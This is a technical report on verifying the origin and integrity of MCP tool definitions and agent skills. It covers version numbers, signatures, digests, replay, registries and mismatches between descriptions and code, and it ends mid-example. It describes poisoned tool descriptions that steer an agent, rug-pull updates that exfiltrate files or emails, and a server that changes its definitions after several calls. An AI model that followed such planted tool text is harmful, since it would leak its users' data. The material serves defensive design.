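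The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that about 20% led to active use, from which it estimates 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi describes these figures as guesses. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, so the package seems to have had little more than one week at Koi's weekly rate, and some of those downloads would have been of clean releases.

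When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Installed copies kept running, but users who wanted to check theirs could no longer find the publisher's details on npm.

### What a version number means in practice

MCP doesn't calculate a version number from the code, so a supplier can rewrite a tool and leave the number at 1.0, or raise the number to 9.0 without changing the tool. A digest, by contrast, changes whenever the data change. The official registry bans editing published entries, but this doesn't stop the supplier of a remote server from replacing the code behind its web address at any time.

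Even honest publishers use version numbers in different ways. Under the common semantic versioning convention, the first number increases when a release breaks existing uses, the second when it adds features and the third when it fixes faults. But the reference MCP server for Git uses dates, such as 2025.12.18, and Microsoft's Azure server has had versions such as 2.0.0-beta.32. A model or program therefore can't use version numbers to determine which of two suppliers' tools is newer or better.

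Even a small version change can matter for security. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared tool releases by sending them the same calls and recording what each one tried to do.

| Server | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, call to create a repository with only a name | 1.3.0 makes it public | 1.4.0 makes it private |
| Azure, call that doesn't mention public network access | 2.0.0-beta.31 turns it on | 2.0.0-beta.32 turns it off |
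| DBHub, call that changes a database in read-only mode | 0.22.2 makes the change | 0.22.6 refuses |

In all three cases, the newer release was safer, so the version number was useful to anyone who knew what had changed. But version numbers alone don't show what changed. DBHub's read-only mode began to block the call somewhere between 0.22.2 and 0.22.6, an increment that would normally suggest minor fixes.

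These differences can cause harm without a false label or an attacker. Suppose a model reads the definition from GitHub's version 1.4.0 and prepares a call to create a repository, leaving out the privacy setting because the default is private. If the server's operator rolls back to version 1.3.0, where the default is public, before the call arrives, the repository will be public. The paper found that ordinary routing and rollbacks can cause such mismatches, because a host may keep a prepared call while the tools behind it change.

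Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, caution against treating a high version number as a sign of careful review in their own library. The library contains 163 agent skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads when a task requires them, rather than MCP tools. Every skill has a version, but they write that the field "records declared compatibility rather than review depth". An extensive revision can leave the first number of the version unchanged if it doesn't break anything.

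The skills' versions are also independent of the library's. The library was at 2.65.0 when Kassis and colleagues described it, while the skill they print as an example was at 1.0. That skill also has a field for the date of its last review, which is more informative than the version, though the publisher fills it in too. Most of the paper's writers work for K-Dense, the company that maintains the library, so they had no obvious reason to play down what its version numbers mean.

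### How common false or missing details are

None of the surveys described here counted how many tools have a false author. To do so, researchers would have to ask the named people and companies whether they made each tool. The surveys instead counted things that are easier to check automatically. For example, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* counted dead links.

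In the library of 163 skills, only four (about 2%) have no named author. Another 131 list K-Dense as the author, 24 list outside contributors, and four come from another public collection. Open directories may have a higher share of missing authors, because this library has a single maintainer who can edit every entry. An author's name is also weak evidence of quality here, since K-Dense warns in its security guidance that outside contributions may receive less review than its own skills.

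Package metadata may also lack a link to the source code. ReversingLabs, a security company, scanned release 1.0.9 of `postmark-mcp`, one of the releases that Koi considers clean. It found no evidence of tampering but flagged components without a declared source repository. The package file that Snyk printed from 1.0.18 has no repository entry either. A missing link is a reason for a reviewer to look more closely, but it wouldn't have distinguished the clean releases from the harmful ones.

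Copied tools are harder to count, because researchers first have to decide what counts as a copy. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study of 7,508 MCP repositories with 87,564 tools. Software first picked out similar pairs of repositories by the share of words they have in common and by a fuzzy fingerprint, which stays similar when a file changes slightly. Researchers then checked candidate pairs by hand and confirmed 60% of those with a high score on shared words and 85% of those with a high fingerprint score.

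These percentages measure how reliable the software was, not what share of MCP tools are copies. A copy isn't necessarily an impersonation, since open-source licences usually allow people to copy and modify code. But the original author's name often remains in the copied files. If someone changes the copied code and leaves the name, the author field becomes misleading even though nobody typed a false name.

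Changes to registry descriptions seem to be concentrated in a few servers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* reports that Bharti tracked 19,099 servers through 120 snapshots over about 89 days. Descriptions changed for only 8.6% of them, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all recorded changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), apparently the paper behind these figures, notes that the data cover only registry text, not the definitions that running servers send. A server like the one in the Deadbugz campaign would therefore count as unchanged.

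Estimates of how many servers are malicious need similar care if they rely on automated scanners. MCPZoo, a large collection of running MCP servers, checked a sample of scanner alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Many listed servers can't be tested at all. In the random draw from the registry, the most common reason for excluding a server was that it never started. This was nearly three times as common as a server requiring credentials the researchers didn't have.

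## What verifying a tool's origin requires

Anyone can type `"author": "elastic-security"` into a tool definition. Before a host can rely on that field, someone has to verify the publisher's identity, and the host has to be able to check that the definition it received is the one the publisher released. MCP requires neither check for tool definitions. The official registry and the large package directories do some of this checking for servers and packages, but not for the text that the model reads.

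### A checked publisher with its own name

Directories usually check whether a publisher controls an account or a domain, and seldom check its legal identity. For example, someone who can change the settings of elastic.co evidently controls that domain, but users have to know for themselves that it belongs to the Elastic they have in mind.

The check is useful only if its result appears in a name that no other publisher can use. The official MCP registry does this with prefixes. According to the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, the owner of the GitHub account `alice` can publish servers under `io.github.alice/`, and the owner of example.com can use `com.example/`. If ten suppliers each list a server called `weather`, the full names will still differ.

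A prefix doesn't prevent lookalikes, because the owner of a domain that closely resembles elastic.co would pass the same check and get an accurate but misleading prefix. Names can also change owners, because domains expire and GitHub sometimes lets a new user register a deleted account's name. The guide ties the prefix to the account's name and doesn't mention a safeguard against a new owner.

### A signature over every field

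A definition can change after the publisher has passed these checks, so the host also has to check the text. It can do this with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a text of any length. The usual function, SHA-256, has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible results, so in practice nobody can write a second definition with the same digest. But anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone doesn't prove that a definition came from Elastic rather than an impostor.

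A signature connects the digest to a publisher. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The host has to get the public key from somewhere other than the server, or an impostor could send its own key along with the definition and the signature would verify.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the author field is true. A stranger could write "elastic-security" in that field and sign the definition with their own registered key. The host should therefore show the user the signer's verified name, or at least compare it with the author field.

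The signature also has to cover every field that someone might rely on. An earlier safeguard from Assay, a project that builds security software for MCP, did not cover them all. Assay's *ADR 011 Tool Signing* describes it as storing the server's ID, the tool's name, and separate digests of the input schema and description. Neither digest covers `readOnlyHint` or the author and version in `_meta`, so both would still match if a supplier relabelled a tool that deletes data as read-only.

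However, a digest that covers every field can trigger unnecessary warnings. FastMCP renamed its key for tags in version 3, so a developer who only upgrades the framework changes the full digest of every tool, and users would be warned about a change that doesn't matter to them.

Some systems sign messages without identifying the publisher. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that inspects traffic between agents and tools, uses HMAC, in which both sides share one secret. HMAC can show that a message came from someone who has the secret, but either side could have produced the message, so a third party can't use HMAC to tell who published a tool.

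### Old versions and revocation

A signature doesn't expire by itself. If a publisher signs version 1.0, finds a mistake in the description and signs version 1.1, the signature on 1.0 remains valid. An attacker can send the old definition again, which is called a replay attack, and bring back text that the publisher has corrected.

One defence against replay is to make each message unique. Shen and colleagues list replay among MCP's threats because the protocol has no built-in nonce (a value used only once) for its sessions. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding a nonce and a timestamp to signed messages, and signing the full tool definition. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, hosts MCPS as an individual's draft but has not adopted it as a standard.

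A nonce stops an attacker from resending a recorded message, but someone who controls the server can still put an old signed definition into a new message. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) addresses this for agent skills by making the version a whole number that only increases. Software that has already received a newer signed version of a skill rejects an older one. Using whole numbers also avoids comparing dates, beta numbers and strings like "1.0". But newly installed software has no record of earlier versions, so it would accept the old one. An expiry date in the signed data, or a trusted list of current versions, would help.

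Publishers also need a way to withdraw a key or a release, and hosts need a way to find out when that happens. In the official registry, a domain owner can publish several public keys, and the troubleshooting section of the authentication guide indicates that the registry tries all the valid ones. A thief with an old private key could therefore keep publishing until the owner deletes the matching record.

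Withdrawing a release is harder. According to the Model Context Protocol FAQ, as of March 2026 publishers could not delete a server from the registry, although the registry's maintainers could remove malicious entries. Removing an entry doesn't uninstall the server, so installed copies keep running, as copies of `postmark-mcp` did.

### Linking source code to the package

A signed definition doesn't identify the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. For a tool that runs on the user's computer, a build attestation can fill part of this gap. The system that builds the package signs a statement that lists the source repository, the code revision and the package's digest. The installer computes the digest of the downloaded package and compares it with the one in the statement. If they match, a reviewer can read the source code knowing that the build system used it to build the package.

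A build attestation doesn't guarantee that a tool's definition will stay the same, because a server can generate its definitions while it runs. The Deadbugz server changed its definitions after a client's third call, and even a perfect build attestation would have remained valid after the change. A host therefore needs to check both the package and the definitions that the running server sends.

### Checking each new copy

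The check must be repeated each time the host fetches the tool list. Since the July 2026 revision, every reply to `tools/list` must include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds the host may treat the list as fresh, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. The default in the official Python kit is zero, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lets the client decide whether to follow the value.

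While a host reuses a list it has already checked, the model gets the same text as before, so a changed description can't reach it. But the host also takes longer to learn that a key has been withdrawn or a description corrected. A second field, `cacheScope`, controls whether a shared program between the server and the host may store the list. If it may, the host can receive the list from that program instead of the server, and a signature would show whether the list had been altered there.

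### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a publisher has signed the `add` tool and the user has approved it. The host removes the signature from the definition, because a signature can't cover itself, and then works through five steps.

1. **Put the definition in a standard form.** The same JSON record can have its fields in a different order or extra spaces, which would change the digest. The host sorts the fields and removes the spaces.
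2. **Compute the digest** of the resulting text.
3. **Verify the signature** with the publisher's public key, and check that the key is still valid and the version isn't older than one the host has already seen.
4. **Compare the digest** with the one the host stored when the user approved the tool.
5. **Ask the user again** if the digests differ, and show what changed.

In standard form, without its tags, the approved definition is a single line. It is broken up here to make it readable:

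```
{"_meta":{"author":"elastic-security","version":"1.0"},
"description":"Add two numbers",
"inputSchema":{"properties":{"int_1":{"type":"integer"},
"int_2":{"type":"integer"}},"required":["int_1","int_2"],
"type":"object"},"name":"add"}
```

Its digest is A. A week later, the host fetches the list again, and the description is now "Add two numbers. Use this tool for every calculation." The version is still 1.0, so a host that compared only versions would miss the change, but the new text has a different digest, B.

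What happens next depends on who made the change.

| What happened | Signature | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy rewrote the description | Fails | B instead of A | The host rejects the tool |
| The publisher rewrote the description and signed it again | Valid | B instead of A | The host asks the user |
| The publisher changed only the code | Valid | Still A | The host notices nothing |

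In the second case, the publisher may have improved the description and forgotten to raise the version. The host can't distinguish that from a rug pull, so a person has to judge the new text. Showing that person the old and new sentences side by side is more helpful than the message "The description of `add` has changed".

The digest in step 4 must be one the host stored itself. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design record for a program that manages MCP servers, discusses SEP-1766, a proposal for servers to publish a digest of each tool. SEP-1766 was still open in May 2026. A server that rewrites a description can publish a matching new digest, so the published digest alone won't expose the change.

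MCP Hangar's developers also require an administrator to approve the first digest the program sees, rather than having the program approve it automatically. If the first definition were already malicious, automatic approval would make it the standard for every later comparison. Requiring an administrator suits a company, but home users have to approve the digest themselves.

### ETDI: signed definitions for MCP

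*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that combines most of these checks. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version and required permissions. The client must verify the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or block calls to it.

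The public key can come with the host application, from a trusted key registry or through a public key infrastructure, a system in which recognised authorities vouch for keys. Bhatt and colleagues leave this choice open, but it matters because whoever distributes the keys decides which provider a valid signature identifies.

#### Versions and renewed approval

Any change to the definition is supposed to come with a new, signed version. The client doesn't rely on the provider for this, however. After verifying the signature, it looks up the definition that the user approved earlier and does one of four things:

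- If the tool is new, it asks for approval.
- If the version is higher, it asks for approval of the new version.
- If the version is the same but the digest differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version is lower, it records a warning.

The third rule catches the rewritten `add` description, but the fourth is incomplete. Bhatt and colleagues' outline of the code includes a comment that a policy should determine whether to allow, warn about or block older versions, but it doesn't include the policy. As written, the code accepts the old version without asking the user and stores it as the approved one. A client copied from the outline would be vulnerable to replay.

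Developers could also store the version in the wrong place. The paper's text includes the version in the signed definition, but the outline verifies the signature over the definition's content and reads the version from a separate field. If an implementation left the version out of the signed content, a proxy could relabel an old definition as a new release without invalidating the signature.

#### Changes in the code

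ETDI's own example of a rug pull is harder to catch than the one with `add`. A tool called "Daily Wallpaper" at first only downloads pictures and sets the desktop background. Its provider later changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The provider keeps the version at 1.0 to avoid a new request for approval.

To help detect such changes, a tool's definition can include a digest of its API contract, a formal description of the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. If the contract changes, its digest changes too, and the client prompts the user again. But Daily Wallpaper could start searching the folder without accepting any new kind of request, so the contract, the definition and both digests could stay the same. A dishonest provider could also change the contract and keep sending the old digest.

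A sandbox would work better here, because the user gave Daily Wallpaper permission to use the internet and change the background, not to read documents.

#### The OAuth and policy layers

A second form of ETDI relies on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access. An identity provider issues a signed token with the tool's ID, version and permitted scopes, and the client accepts tokens only from issuers it trusts. Issuers can revoke a token if a provider's key leaks, which plain signatures alone don't allow.

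The token is less precise than a digest of the whole definition, because it still matches if the description changes while the tool's ID, version and scopes stay the same. The client therefore also needs the stored digest. Bhatt and colleagues are not entirely consistent about when a tool needs a new version. They first require one for any change to the definition, but later mention only security-relevant changes, such as those to permissions and schemas.

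A third layer, a policy engine, checks individual calls. It allows or refuses each call based on the tool's verified identity, the action, the resource and the context, such as the time or the user's department. It can also limit which tools may call each other, for example to stop a tool with few privileges from using a more powerful one. With verified identities, a company could let only one named provider's tool read certain files.

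#### How far the testing went

Bhatt and colleagues published a modified version of MCP's Python kit to show that ETDI is feasible. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how many attacks ETDI blocks, how much delay it adds or whether users understand the requests for renewed approval. Its conclusion that ETDI "effectively mitigates" tool poisoning and rug pulls therefore rests on the design. The argument from design is strong against a proxy that alters a signed definition, because forging a modern signature without the key is infeasible. If a provider signs poisoned text, however, ETDI can show who signed it but doesn't prevent the attack.

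### Which check catches which forgery

The table assumes that the host performs every check correctly.

| Forgery | Check that catches it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor signs a definition with a false author | Comparing the author with the signer's checked name | The host shows only the author field |
| An impostor copies a server's short name | The publisher's prefix | The user overlooks the prefix |
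| A supplier rewrites an approved description and keeps version 1.0 | Comparing the digest with the approved one | The user accepts the change without reading it |
| A proxy rewrites a field | The signature | The signature doesn't cover the field |
| An attacker sends an old signed definition | A version number that can only rise, or an expiry date | The host has never seen the newer version |
| A package doesn't come from its stated source code | The build attestation | The installer doesn't require one |
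| An attacker takes over the publisher's release system | None until someone notices and revokes the release | Installed copies keep running |
| The real publisher adds harmful code | None | The new release has a correct name, version and signature |
| A remote server changes its code but not its definitions | None | The user can't inspect the code |

If the publisher itself releases a harmful version of a package, the new digest shows that the package has changed, and a cautious company could review the code before updating. But the release would pass every origin check, so the company would have to find the harmful line by reading or testing the code.

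### What the official registry checks

The official MCP registry verifies that a publisher controls a server's name before it accepts an entry. If the name uses a GitHub prefix, the publisher logs in through GitHub. If it uses a domain, the publisher creates a key pair and puts the public key either in the domain's DNS settings or in a file at a fixed address on its website. The registry then checks that the publisher holds the matching private key.

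Only the owners of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name. Ordinary members used to be able to as well, so any of them could add a server in the organisation's name or overwrite an existing one.

After verifying a publisher's name, the registry must also check that the package listed under it belongs to that publisher. Otherwise, a stranger could list Postmark's package under their own prefix and appear to be its maker. For most types of package, the registry therefore looks for the server's name inside the package, as Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains.

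| Package type | What the registry looks for |
|---|---|
| npm | The server's name in the `mcpName` field of the package file |
| PyPI and NuGet | The server's name in the README, even in a hidden comment |
| Container image | The server's name in a label on the image |
| MCPB bundle | "mcp" in the download address, and a SHA-256 digest in the registry entry |

For the first three rows, the registry entry and the package point to each other, so only someone who can edit both can create the link. An impostor can still copy the code, put their own server name in it and publish it as a new package, but its registry entry will have the impostor's prefix.

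MCPB bundles, files that contain a complete server, follow a different rule that requires no server name inside the bundle. The registry doesn't check whether the digest is right, but MCP clients do before installation. This check protects users if someone replaces the file later, but it doesn't show that the person who listed the bundle also made it.

These checks have failed at least once. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-45781*, the registry skipped the label check on a container image if the service hosting the image said it had received too many requests. Any logged-in publisher could then link their server name to an image they didn't control. Version 1.7.9 of the registry's software fixed the error. A safer design refuses the entry whenever it can't complete the check, though this also turns away some honest publishers when the hosting service is busy.

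The registry leaves scanning for malicious code to the package directories and to marketplaces that reuse its entries. The Model Context Protocol overview advises host applications to get their data from these marketplaces, not directly from the registry. The user therefore benefits from the verified prefix only if both the marketplace and the host display it. A marketplace that showed only the title "Weather" would omit the prefix, the part the registry had checked.

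None of this covers tool definitions, which the registry's entries don't contain. The Model Context Protocol's list of accepted proposals, which has entries up to October 2026, includes no titles about signing tool definitions.

### What package directories and other catalogues check

PyPI separates verified from unverified details on each project's page. It lists the maintainers' accounts as verified and the author's name as unverified, because it takes the name from the package's own metadata. A link to a source repository can count as verified if PyPI has confirmed the connection, for example because the release came from that repository's automated build. MCP hosts could divide a tool's details in the same way, though almost everything in a tool's definition would be unverified.

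npm offers build attestations under the name "provenance". A publisher who builds a package on a supported service, such as GitHub Actions, can attach a signed statement that links it to a repository, a revision and a set of build instructions. The feature is optional, so a missing statement doesn't mean that a package is malicious.

npm's statements rely on Sigstore, a public signing service. The build system proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. It signs the statement, and a public log records the signature. The publisher doesn't have to keep a private key for years, and anyone can search the log for releases that the publisher didn't intend. Assay's record lists this kind of signing as still to come for its own tool definitions.

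An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produces it, so SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, grades builds. Level 1 requires a statement of how the package was built, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that statement, and level 3 requires stronger protection against tampering during the build. But even a well-protected service follows the project's build instructions. In the `elementary-data` attack, the project's own system built and signed the forged release.

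Docker runs a catalogue of MCP servers packaged as container images and builds some of the images itself. It signs these and supplies an attestation and a list of their components. The signature identifies Docker as the builder, but someone else may have written the original code.

The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, comes closest to signing a tool definition. Each agent has a card, a JSON record of its provider, version and skills, which the provider can sign in a standard form. Changing the version or a skill's description then invalidates the signature. Signing is optional here too, and the recipient still needs a reason to trust the signing key.

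### Remote servers

When a host opens an encrypted connection to a remote server, it checks the domain's certificate to confirm that it has reached, say, `mcp.example.com`. The encryption keeps outsiders from altering the traffic. The certificate doesn't identify the code running on the server, and the operator can replace that code between two calls without changing the certificate, the address or the tool definitions.

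Model Context Protocol's *Remote servers* warns that the protocol's registry verifies that a publisher controls a server's name, but not that the publisher controls its web address. A publisher who owns example.com can list `com.example/weather` and point it to an address on another company's domain. Several publishers can also list the same address under different names, and the maintainers warn users not to take a shared address as a sign of ownership or endorsement.

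A host can itself compare the domain in a server's name with the domain in its address. If `com.example/weather` leads to an address on example.com, the same publisher probably controls both. A mismatch may be innocent, because many companies rent their servers from a hosting provider. This comparison doesn't work for GitHub prefixes such as `io.github.alice`, which don't identify who runs a domain.

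MCP's existing login rules mostly let a server decide whether to accept a client. CapiscIO's *MCP Server Identity Discovery* proposes that servers also present an identity that the client can verify separately from the network address and check for revocation. CapiscIO sells identity products for agents, and its proposal isn't part of MCP. Such an identity could move with a publisher from one hosting company to another, which a domain certificate can't do, but it would still identify the operator rather than the code.

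Identifying the code itself would require evidence from the machine that runs it. Some processors can sign a digest of the software loaded into a protected area, and a client could compare that digest with the one for a published build. The operator would need suitable hardware and a build that others can reproduce or at least verify. The tool might also call a second service, whose code the processor can't measure. For most remote tools, the user has to rely on the operator and limit the data and permissions the tool receives.

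### Costs and objections

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign definitions that pass every check. Metere's design explicitly leaves this attack out of scope, and Bhatt and colleagues list key management among the difficulties of adopting ETDI. Short-lived certificates reduce the risk, but a thief who controls the account or build system that obtains them can still sign definitions without stealing a key.

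Fast revocation can also conflict with other protections. In Metere's design, the software locks its list of trusted signers at startup so that an agent under attack can't add one. The lock also prevents removals, so if a signer's key leaks during a session, the operator has to restart the software to revoke that key.

Verification is most burdensome for small publishers. A hobbyist can get a GitHub prefix for free by logging in, but a domain costs money and its owner has to keep a private key safe. According to the registry's authentication guide, the version of OpenSSL that comes with macOS can't create the default type of key, a DNS record under the wrong subdomain fails, and a website's bot protection can block the registry's check. Organisations currently can't use the interactive login and have to publish through GitHub Actions or with a personal access token.

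If hosts refused every unsigned tool, users would lose many harmless tools from small publishers, while a company with a security department could easily comply. MCP Hangar's developers rejected a strict rule of this kind because it would break existing servers. An administrator can instead block servers without digests, warn about them or let them run in a restricted mode. This flexibility lets small publishers keep offering their tools, but it also lets attackers skip signing, and the outcome then depends on whether anyone heeds the warning.

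Renewed approval has the same weakness. If a user has 100 tools and each definition changes once a month, a host that requests approval for every change will do so about three times a day, nearly always for spelling corrections and new features. Users who already accept every tool call are unlikely to read these requests more carefully. Bhatt and colleagues recognise that such requests need careful design, but a host could also reduce their number. It could accept a new description automatically if the signer is unchanged and the tool has no access to private data, and ask the user about changes to permissions, annotations or the signer. Under that rule, the new sentence in the `add` tool's description, "Use this tool for every calculation", would reach the model without anyone reading it.

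## What a verified origin does not prove

A host can check who published a tool and whether the tool has changed since the user approved it. Neither check shows that the tool behaves as described.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a real server of a tool described as "Echo a message as a tool." Its code returns the message along with a secret key that it reads from the server's environment settings. Even if the publisher signed the definition and the package, and a user approved both, the description would still omit the key.

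| Claim | Evidence | For the echo tool |
|---|---|---|
| This publisher made it | A valid signature and a checked publisher name | True |
| This is the approved version | A digest that matches the stored one | True |
| It does what it says | Nothing in the signature or the digest | False |

The signature is valid because the publisher signed both this description and this code. Verifying it doesn't check whether the description matches what the code does. Metere similarly argues that a signature on an agent skill shows that somebody endorsed the skill at some time, so a signed skill is still untrusted code.

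A tool's behavior can change even when its package still matches the digest. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its main code from an outside address while it runs. Whoever controls that address can change what the tool does without changing the package that the user approved.

### Comparing the code with the description

If the source code is available, a reviewer can compare it with the description. Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, that does this for MCP tools. It counts a tool as inconsistent in either of two cases:

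```
claimed function ≠ actual function
or
at least one actual side effect is missing from the description
```

The program collects the tool's main function, the helper functions it calls (up to three levels deep) and sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, the program uses a further prompt to decide between them.

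Asking both questions was necessary. On 400 tools that the researchers labeled by hand, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. The full procedure found 97.5%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

Shi and colleagues ran the program on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. The program flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030, or 11.2%. The flagged tools came from 35% of the servers.

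The most common fault, found in 35.4% of the flagged tools, was a description that overstated what the code could do. One tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange was described as asking the user for confirmation first, but its code submitted the order directly. In about a quarter of the flagged tools, the main fault was undisclosed side effects. For example, a tool described as a converter for local PDF files uploaded them to an outside service.

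The program probably misses more inconsistent tools than the 97.5% suggests. The hand-labeled sample contained 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had cleared, but in the full collection cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. Five of the 200 cleared tools were inconsistent. If that rate held for all 15,123 cleared tools, about 380 would be inconsistent. The program would then have found about 83% of all inconsistent tools, and their true share of the collection would be about 13%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but correcting for the makeup of the sample clearly lowers the 97.5%.

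Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, examined 10,240 MCP servers and found that about 13% had substantial mismatches. The similar percentage is partly a coincidence, because they compared whole servers rather than single tools, used READMEs and manifests, and deliberately ignored cases where the code did less than documented. They were looking for undocumented functions, such as those for submitting and cancelling orders in `longport-mcp`, a server for a brokerage's interface. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt this method and ran it on their own 197 confirmed mismatches, it caught 90, although some of those it missed were of the kind it was designed to ignore.

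Parameters have the same problem. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) counted 3,449 cases across 10,831 servers where a parameter's description didn't match the schema or the code. Li, Qiao and Gao found that models rely heavily on parameters when they choose a tool, so an honest mistake in a description could send a request to the wrong tool.

Mismatches are much more common in agent skills, at least by one measure. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, sorted the behaviour of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry into 29 capabilities, such as reading files or using credentials. In 80.0% of the skills, the declared capabilities differed from the actual ones. This measure is strict, because it counts even a skill that reads a file without declaring it. Of the mismatches their software classified, it attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to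 malicious intent, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

| Study | Sample | Share with a mismatch | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 17,030 MCP tools with descriptions | 11.2% | 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools, 5 misses among 200 cleared |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 10,240 MCP servers | About 13% | A rebuilt version caught 90 of 197 mismatches in Shi and colleagues' set |
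| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 agent skills | 80.0% | Hand check of 150 mismatches, which didn't cover intent |

A mismatch is also not necessarily an attack. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026), which covers 1,182 manually confirmed mismatches in 575 skills, makes that distinction in its title. Conversely, a program good at finding mismatches can miss malware. Wu and colleagues also used their evidence to detect malicious skills, and found at least 96% of the synthetic attacks in each of two test sets but only 28 of 44 real malicious skills.

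### Running the tool in isolation

A tester can also run a tool in a sandbox and record which files it opens, which addresses it contacts and what it returns. With the echo tool, the tester would plant a fake secret and see it come back in the reply.

Testing a running server can reveal things that its code alone doesn't. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that static analysis, which means examining code or registry entries without running anything, can't show how an operator has configured a live server or whether the server enforces its access rules. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared static analysis with sandbox testing on nine servers with deliberate security flaws. The sandbox caught all seven JavaScript servers, which static analysis had missed. Because all nine servers had flaws, the comparison doesn't show how often either method raises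 false alarms on harmless ones.

A sandbox test covers only the calls the tester makes, so the Deadbugz server would have passed a test of one or two calls. Malicious code can also wait for a certain date or check whether it is running in a sandbox. If the tool runs on a remote server, the tester sees requests and replies but not what the operator does with the data.

The test also has to be repeated for each release. A sandbox that captured outgoing email would probably have exposed the hidden BCC address in `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16, but the same test on 1.0.15 would have found nothing.

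### Review by a registry

A registry could do these checks once for everyone. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries reject tools with clear mismatches, demand evidence for tools that can do serious damage, and show users the results.

Wu and colleagues' software flagged 2,490 of the OpenClaw skills for mandatory security review, because they seemed to contain multi-step attacks, and another 8,389 for a lighter review. At half an hour each, these reviews would take about 5,400 hours, not counting reviews of later updates. A further 28,940 skills only needed better documentation.

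Reviewers could start with the 8% of servers that had 60% of the inconsistent tools in Shi and colleagues' data. Software can easily find these servers and send their publishers requests to correct the descriptions. That should work well with careless publishers, who seem to be the majority, but a dishonest one would make the next mismatch harder to find.

### Four verification levels for skills

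Metere's *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (May 2026) turns the results of such checks into permissions. Each skill's signed record has one of four levels. The level determines when the runtime (the software that loads the skill and carries out its actions) has to ask a person before doing something irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment.

| Level | What someone has checked | What the runtime permits |
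|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing. This is the default, even for a signed skill | No irreversible action without approval |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its list of capabilities | Irreversible actions on the list, without asking a person |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to cause damage | The same, but the runtime stops the session if its log doesn't match the actual changes |
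| Formal | An analysis tool has proved that the skill stays within its list | The same as for "tested" |

Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. Reversible actions go ahead at every level, because the runtime holds them in a buffer and can undo them. The paper is less clear about actions that aren't on a skill's list. In one part the runtime refuses them outright, while in another it refers them to an approval process that may involve a person.

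A supplier can't raise its own skill's level by writing "tested" in the record, because the runtime rejects any level that the signer has no authority to give. The runtime also never raises a level during a session. The `trustedHint` proposal for MCP has no comparable safeguard.

Metere prefers fixed levels to a trust score because an agent might gain permissions little by little by arguing for a higher score. Fixed levels require someone to make a definite decision, which others can audit and revoke. But the levels are coarse, so a skill that barely passed its test gets the same permissions as one that passed a much harder test.

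The "tested" level depends on comparing, after a run, the changes that actually happened with the irreversible actions logged as approved and completed. The two must match on each action and its target. If the log has one approved deletion but two files are missing, the skill fails.

Metere tested this comparison in 27,000 simulated runs. The comparison raised no false alarms in the 5,400 clean runs and detected the fault in all 21,600 others. These faults were of the four types it is designed to detect, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The comparison doesn't detect wrong content in the right file, or a skill that only reads data and leaks it through a hidden channel.

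In a second test, language models wrote 4,816 adversarial requests, and the open-source runtime blocked 76.3% of them. According to Metere, the rest were requests that the models had failed to make harmful. Neither test measured whether the four levels reduce harm or whether people read approval requests more carefully when they get fewer. Metere's company makes the software used in the tests.

### Capability claims backed by evidence

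Suppliers could also publish evidence along with their claims. Mittal (2026) proposes this for agents and MCP tools in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, based on the economist George Akerlof's account of markets where buyers can't see quality. If buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they offer an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and leave, so the average quality falls, and so does the price.

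Tool suppliers face a similar problem, since a reliable tool and an unreliable one can have the same description. Suppose half the tools give a correct result 92% of the time and the other half 55%. A caller who can't tell them apart expects 73.5% from each:

```
0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.735
```

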